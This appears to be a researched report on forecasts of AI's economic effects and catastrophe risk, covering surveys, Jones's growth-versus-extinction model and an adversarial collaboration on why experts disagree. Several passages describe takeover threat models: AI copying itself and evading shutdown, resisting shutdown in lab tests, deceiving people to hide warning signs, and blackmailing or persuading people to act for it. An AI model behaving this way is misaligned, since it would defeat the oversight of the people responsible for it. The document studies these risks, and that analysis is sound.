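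The economists thought AI would probably make substantial progress by 2030, but on average they gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. They also expected even very capable systems to take time to affect the economy. Karger and colleagues had told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. In explaining their forecasts, the economists mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the gradual spread of earlier technologies.

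The economists also expected rapid progress to have drawbacks. They predicted that the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

### How large the overall effect might be

Growth and death rates don't measure everything a technology changes, so LEAP also includes a question about AI's overall importance. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they affect society. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9, the technology of a millennium, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

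In the eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 30% chance of being at level 7 or below in 2040, 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

LEAP had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Of these respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. But the outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

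The scale measures how much AI changes society, for better or worse. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to end civilisation could both choose level 10.

### Expecting both great benefit and disaster

The survey of machine-learning authors by Grace and colleagues did separate good outcomes from bad ones. Someone might have divided 100% between its five long-run outcomes like this:

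| Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

A person can consistently think good outcomes are more than three times as likely as bad ones and also see an 8% chance of something like human extinction, because the probabilities cover different possible futures. In 2023, about a third of respondents were optimistic overall but gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of respondents thought both extremes were possible.

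Calling such people optimists or pessimists therefore leaves out most of what they believe, as well as how much is at stake in each outcome. The imaginary respondent could reasonably want to stop AI development if they think extinction is far worse than flourishing is good, or to speed it up if they think the reverse. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

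### Experts and the public

The public expects much less benefit from AI than experts do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, conducted between August and October 2024. One covered 5,410 American adults and the other 1,013 people in the US who had written or presented work for AI conferences.

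| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The two groups agree about several dangers, so they differ mainly in what they hope for. Only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections, and more than half in each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

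Pew's experts are not a representative sample of the field. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have lowered the overall figure to about 50%. People who make a living from AI also have good reason to expect it to benefit them personally.

LEAP's eighth wave included a similar question about the next 20 years in the United States. Among experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, close to Pew's figure, as did 69.8% of superforecasters. Among the public, 42% did, far above Pew's 17%. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, while LEAP's members of the public have agreed to answer regular surveys about AI and may be more interested in it than most Americans, so the higher figure doesn't show that Americans have become more positive about AI.

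Most of LEAP's experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems and making difficult decisions, but 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among the public, 66.7% said the same about relationships.

### Counting lives on both sides

Willis and colleagues had no common unit for calculating AI's net risk, and deaths are the obvious candidate. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Since the Forecasting Research Institute counts only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity as catastrophes, the difference is at least 64 million expected deaths at today's population. If rapid progress also prevented 1.15 million deaths a year from the three infectious diseases between 2050 and 2100, it would save about 58 million people.

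The totals are close only because each leaves out so much. Cancer and cardiovascular disease kill more than 30 million people a year, and reducing those deaths by 5% would save another 75 million lives over the same 50 years. The expected deaths from a catastrophe would be ten times higher if it killed everyone. Neither adjustment isolates the effect of faster AI progress.

A count of deaths also leaves out everything people do with their lives. To include income, an analyst needs a monetary value for a year of life, and Jones's model starts with that value.

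### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the society switches the AI off, consumption stays at its new level and the risk ends. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

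Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. In the US this gives about $250,000 for a year of life, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of losing everything therefore costs about 6% of consumption for each year of life at stake, while the extra growth is worth 10%. The society should start using the AI. In general, it should continue as long as:

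Yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

The value of a year of life is measured in multiples of yearly consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

How rich people are by then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. This is "logarithmic" utility, where utility is an economist's measure of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses these formulas for a consumption level c, with today's US average counted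 as 1:

Value of a year of life, γ = 1: 6 + log c

Value of a year of life, γ = 2: 7c − 1

Both equal 6 today. To reach 10 when γ is 1, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow to about 55 times its present level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^−0.4, or 67%. When γ is 2, consumption only has to rise to 11/7, or 1.57, times its present level.

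| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

So the same society, facing the same danger, should accept either a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction, depending on γ, which has nothing to do with AI. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values of γ is right. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but a government can't use it to decide what to do.

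### Why even unlimited wealth may not justify the risk

In a second version, society decides once whether to use the AI and faces the risk of extinction only at the start, so the model gives the highest risk worth taking. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, either growth jumps to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity.

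| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The surprising 7.1% figure reflects how little extra consumption can add to utility when γ is 2. Life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would deliver much of that improvement anyway, which roughly halves the risk society should accept to get it immediately.

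When γ is exactly 1, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. LEAP's forecast of flat life satisfaction is also evidence for a γ above 1. If decades of much faster growth would barely change how people rate their lives, extra consumption probably loses its value quickly. The evidence is indirect, though, because people may raise their standards as their lives improve, and so give a better life the same rating.

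Longer lives justify accepting more extinction risk than extra consumption does, because added years don't lose value the way added consumption does. Years gained through medicine are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. When γ is 2, doubling life expectancy to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, far more than infinite wealth does.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. If AI also halves death rates, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even when γ is 3. This is partly because the model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive, and lower death rates make the population larger. Readers who doubt that extra people can compensate for a risk of extinction have reason to give this result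 little weight.

### LEAP's forecasts in the same formula

Jones's scenarios are more extreme than LEAP's. If the formula instead compares 5% growth and a life expectancy of 95 with 2% growth and a life expectancy of 85, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 23% when γ is 1, 9% when it is 2 and 7% when it is 3. Without the ten extra years of life, the figure for a γ of 2 falls from 9% to about 3%, so most of the case for taking the risk there comes from medical gains.

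In Jones's model, people care only about their own chance of dying, so whether LEAP's eight extra percentage points of catastrophe risk are too much depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If a typical catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying would rise by about 0.8 percentage points, well below any of the limits. If it killed everyone, the risk would rise by 8 points, which is just under the limit when γ is 2 and over it when γ is 3.

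These limits are probably too high. The formula assumes that faster growth and longer lives begin immediately, last forever and reach everyone, whereas LEAP's figures are for 2050 and 2100, and its life expectancy figure is for one rich country. Jones also points out that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's chance of dying is the same, and for these people the limits would be lower still.

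The model also treats the choice as now or never. Jones acknowledges that safety research might reduce the risk, in which case waiting could be best. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that extends the model, considers how long society should pause. Its original calculation contained an error. The code released with a correction in August 2025 shows that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

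### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI would mean more deaths if AI would have cured people who die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) builds an argument on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. Giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed.

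If people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Critics reply that a policy with a 97% chance of killing everyone is terrible, whatever it does to average life expectancy. A higher life expectancy also doesn't by itself make a launch acceptable, since people may care about much besides how long they can expect to live.

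Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only existing people. Its largest omission is therefore the loss of all future generations, which is the main reason many philosophers treat extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom had planned to consider future generations too but left that for later work, and he warns in the forum version of the paper that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to make extinction risk a serious subject.

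### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk that a few companies and governments choose to run, and no one has asked the world's population for consent. This lack of consent would be an objection even if the expected benefits were larger than the expected harms. People usually accept that a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, however good the odds are.

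The people making decisions about AI also expect to benefit more from it than the others who would share the danger. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. If both groups are right about themselves, most people would be taking the risk for someone else's benefit, though the public may be wrong.

Jones's model avoids the problem by giving everyone the same consumption, but Jones notes that rich and poor people would choose differently. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, because extra income would greatly improve their life. Someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. On this reasoning, the poor have the most reason to want rapid progress, if they receive a fair share of the gains.

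The forecasts suggest that the benefits may not be shared evenly. LEAP's experts expect rapid progress to add more to growth in rich countries than in poor ones, and the economists expect wealth to become more concentrated within the United States. A worker who loses a job to AI could end up with a lower income while also facing the risk of extinction, and would then be worse off at any value of γ.

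Governments could redistribute the gains from AI, but people disagree about how. Of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, 71.8% supported retraining workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public favoured all three. Such policies would most help people in countries that can tax the companies and investors who profit from AI. People elsewhere would face the same risk of extinction, but their share of the benefits would have to come from cheaper goods, better medicine or foreign governments.

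## Why do experts disagree?

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe mainly because they expect different things to happen after 2030 and trust different kinds of evidence. The most detailed study of the question, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. After eight weeks, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Both sides could explain each other's arguments but were not convinced by them.

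### Disagreement and doubt

In LEAP's first three waves, about half of the spread in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose two experts forecast the share of office work that AI will do in 2030. One expects 20%, give or take 10 points, and the other expects 40%, also give or take 10. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which here has two equal parts:

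Each expert's own uncertainty: 10² = 100

Disagreement (each forecast is 10 points from their average of 30%): 10² = 100

If the two experts settled on 30%, half the variance would remain, because both would still be unsure. So even perfect agreement among LEAP's experts would leave a wide range of possible futures.

The two sides are much further apart on existential catastrophe. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried person on the other side put it at 2.4%, so the two sides' estimates didn't overlap. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and a random sample of experts would include many whose views fall in between.

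### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Well-known researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). One possible explanation is that some experts have never studied the case for worry. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, supports this. It found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

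Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show which causes which. The survey by Grace and colleagues is evidence against a link between familiarity and worry, because respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. A better test would be to teach sceptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds, and the adversarial collaboration came close to doing that.

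### Eight weeks of organised argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants for a project in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject specialists. All 11 sceptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

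The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and could question specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Both groups then debated on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

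The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. The table shows the groups' estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
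| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's estimates fell only slightly, and the sceptics had little to do with it. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had come to think an AI takeover might not be an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

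Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the opposing side mostly matched what their opponents wrote. They may still have needed more time, or they may have been able to summarise an argument without grasping why others find it powerful. The median sceptic also spent 80 hours on the project, compared with only 31 for the median concerned participant.

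Scholars who disagree in other fields don't change their minds easily either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts for the most promising. Almost all of these will have an answer by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person should think if it didn't happen, since the two cases have to average out to that person's overall estimate. In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself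 and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate should be:

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

A useful crux has a reasonable chance of happening and makes a large difference to the estimate. The table gives median answers for six events by 2030. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: sceptics |
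|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most careful experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
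| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| An international agreement stops AI development for six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |

The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together, but it wouldn't bring them very close. For the pair of opponents with the median result, the gap between their estimates was 22.7 percentage points. A finding of dangerous abilities would widen it to 30.3 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. No such finding by 2030 would narrow it to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is:

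0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The gap between the two sides would shrink by about one point, or 5.35% on the logarithmic measure used by Rosenberg and colleagues. It would shrink because worried people would become less worried if nothing happened, so the two sides wouldn't both move toward a middle position.

The groups also trust different people. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change theirs at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. They may be deferring to their own side, but this can also be reasonable, because when someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, it suggests that they have seen new evidence.

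Some popular topics hardly affected the estimates. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the US government required tests of AI systems before deployment, or if AI became a partisan issue. Growth of 4% has happened before without AI, so it would be weak evidence about the danger.

People who give small estimates should also expect them to change little. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a sceptic may be willing to change their mind and still expect the next few years to make almost no difference to their estimate.

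### Similar fears on different timescales

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes. The list covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. These are the median chances of at least one of them happening in each period:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
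|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a severe outcome and the sceptics a 30% chance. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead, because medians from different questions need not be consistent. On either figure, the sceptics think advanced AI is dangerous, but they expect most of the danger after 2100, whereas the concerned group expects almost all of it before then.

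This agreement helps show where the two groups differ, though it doesn't show that either is right, since nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics answered "never".

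### How fast capabilities will grow

The sceptics expect a long delay partly because the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. Physical skills may also take longer to automate than reasoning, and an AI system would need some control over the physical world to gain power over it. Some sceptics thought that developers would run short of useful data, or that real understanding would require a new scientific idea. Even a very capable system takes time to spread through an economy. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

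The concerned participants argued that developers could get most of the way to advanced AI by combining existing methods and adding computing power. They also argued that once AI can do AI research, it can help build its successor more cheaply and quickly than human researchers could, and the successor can do the same. It would not need robots to act in the world, they said, because it could pay, persuade or blackmail people, or use computer networks.

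Progress since 2023 fits the concerned group's expectations better, at least for work done on computers. The United Nations panel found no slowdown by mid-2026 and some signs of acceleration. The sceptics' points about factories, robots and slow adoption by customers are harder to dismiss, because better test scores are weak evidence against them.

Rapid economic growth would not settle the argument. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth would show that AI was powerful, but also that people had controlled it well enough to profit from it.

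### Whether advanced AI would pursue harmful goals

The two sides are furthest apart on what AI might do without a human telling it to. These are their median probabilities for human extinction by 2100, by cause:

| Cause | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned divided by sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
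| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The concerned group relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make money would both benefit from more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. A system could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them. It might also learn a goal that looks right in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Limiting a system's goals could help, but one concerned participant argued that somebody will eventually build a system without such limits, and that the limited ones may be too weak to stop it.

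Sceptics reply that an AI system could have any of a huge number of goals, few of which require killing everyone. An indifferent system might ignore people. One sceptic pointed out that humans kill cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Deception and violence also take resources and carry risks, so a capable system may find easier ways to achieve its goals. And because developers train AI on human writing and correct its behaviour, it may acquire human values.

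The cockroach comparison is a better reply to the fear that AI would exterminate people deliberately than to the fear that it would wipe them out as a side effect. People have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking their habitat. But the concerned group also has to show that an AI system would pursue a goal relentlessly enough to do the same to people, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish that. In 2023 the sceptics could say that nobody had seen such behaviour. That reply is weaker now that AI systems have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, although this falls far short of seeking power in the world.

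### Whether society would react in time

Many sceptics expect AI to cause smaller disasters before it could cause a catastrophe. Governments and companies would then tighten controls, as they have for other dangerous technologies, and would have time to learn by trial and error. Even imperfect safeguards could prevent the worst outcomes. Other AI systems might also stop a single system from taking over, since many would have reasons to do so.

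The concerned group thinks competition will make people careless. The more valuable AI becomes, the more a company or country gives up by slowing down, so cooperation may become hardest when it is most needed. A system that can deceive people could also hide the warning signs until it was too late to act.

This is the only dispute in which participants changed their minds during the project because of events. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made governments more likely to slow AI development.

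Warning events can lead experts to raise or lower their estimates of risk. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for quick forecasts, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI had caused a series of increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. In a longer exercise on the same subject, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Such incidents would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also provoke a strong response. Some concerned participants reasoned the same way about the METR question, since a test that finds dangerous abilities has worked.

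### How hard it is to kill almost everyone

Humans live on every continent, on remote islands and in isolated villages, so sceptics argue that even a terrible war or pandemic would leave many survivors. They also argue that an AI system would have little reason to look for the survivors. To count as an existential catastrophe in this project, the event would also have to prevent recovery for a million years.

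Some concerned participants replied that an AI system willing to kill most people would have no reason to spare the rest. It might see the survivors as a threat or want the resources they live on. It could also kill them without trying, by building on such a scale that the Earth became uninhabitable.

To find out how much of the gap depended on the difficulty of killing everyone, the researchers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median estimate rose to 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from more than 150 to 32, so the difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the disagreement. But the gap in percentage points widened.

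A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of those he expected from an AI takeover. In one of his examples, AI systems compete peacefully in the economy, respect most property rights and end up owning almost everything. Humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost control of their future. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates disputes over definitions from disputes over facts, causes and morals. This dispute is partly over definitions, because two people could expect the same takeover and disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

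### Where the burden of proof lies

Sceptics start by noting that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a very capable system, it has to acquire dangerous goals, safeguards have to fail, and it has to kill everyone. If there are six such steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is only 1.6%.

The concerned group starts from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and asks what would have to go right for people to survive alongside something more intelligent. If survival depends on six things and each has a 90% chance of going right, there is a 53% chance that all six do and a 47% chance of disaster. Both calculations assume that each probability already accounts for the earlier steps. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the results depend heavily on which steps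 are listed.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about why experts disagree. One suggested that worried people need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. Another accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter also counted it as evidence against a case if it fails to persuade careful people with no obvious reason for bias. A third replied that superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, so their doubts about a much longer-term question deserve less weight.

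Even a small chance of extinction may be too large to ignore. Several sceptics accepted this, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. So people whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 can still agree that the danger deserves action, although they may disagree about how much to give up to reduce it.

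### Three views of what AI is

These disputes stem from different ideas about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), based partly on workshops with more than 300 participants, divides the policy debate into three views. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work.

| View | Who or what acts | Typical comparison | Main dangers |
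|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | People who sell, promote and buy AI | Cryptocurrency and earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted investment, products that don't work |
| Normal technology | People and organisations that use AI | Steam power and electricity | Unreliable systems in critical places, too much trust in them, wider access to dangerous skills |
| Autonomous power | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Evolution, pandemics | Loss of control, concentration of power |

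People who hold the mirage view think that AI's limits will persist and that companies attract money by exaggerating its abilities. They see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from fraud, bias and bad purchasing decisions. The gains in capability since 2024 are strong evidence against the claim that AI's limits will persist. But those gains don't rule out a financial bubble, because a technology can work well and still lose investors a lot of money.

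Under the normal-technology view, AI could matter as much as electricity, but factories needed decades to reorganise around electric power before they got most of the benefit. People who hold the autonomous-power view think AI is different from electricity because it could pursue goals and design better versions of itself. They also expect the largest benefits, since a system capable enough to escape control could also transform science and medicine.

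The Federation of American Scientists points out that people from different camps are often discussing different things. One may be considering a model's test scores, another a government department that bought a useless system, and a third how future machines might behave. The word "safety" can also mean preventing accidents, stopping attackers or controlling a system with goals of its own, so evidence that reassures someone about accidents may not reassure someone worried about attackers.

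Both groups in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century, so hardly any participants held the mirage view. The sceptics were closer to the normal-technology view, and some said they expected AI to remain more of a tool than an agent.

### Fast capabilities, slower institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could have a large impact but reject the idea of it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. On this normal-technology view, AI changes society only as fast as institutions adapt to it. Supporters also point to the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A model may solve a difficult coding problem once and then fail on a closely related one, so current systems work better alongside people than in place of them.

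A high test score doesn't show that a system is dependable, so rapid progress on tests is less of a problem for them than for someone who calls AI a mirage. People who hold the autonomous-power view think the same progress could let AI automate more and more of AI research, which would speed up its own development.

The argument that slow institutions will make change gradual is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, which have rules to follow and staff to retrain. It is weaker for criminals, who need nobody's approval to use a new tool, which is a good reason to invest in society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It is also weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. For them, the case for gradual change depends more on how much of the research still needs people. If choosing what to study still takes human judgement,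 AI will speed up experiments more than research as a whole. If AI learns to make those choices well, the companies building it could move much faster than the institutions that have to adapt to it.

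## How reliable have expert judgements been?

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Those forecasts were about things like test scores and mathematical proofs, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. When estimating very unlikely events, similar people can also give very different answers if researchers change only the format of the question.

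### The 2022 tournament, three years on

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Both groups of forecasters did badly on the AI questions. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

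| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' olympiad forecast was only slightly less wrong than the superforecasters'. Their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95 respectively, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

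Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to be optimistic about one's own field.

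Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules that need no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

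The institute says these rules succeeded partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. This makes track records less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe, because a person who always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until the first one happens.

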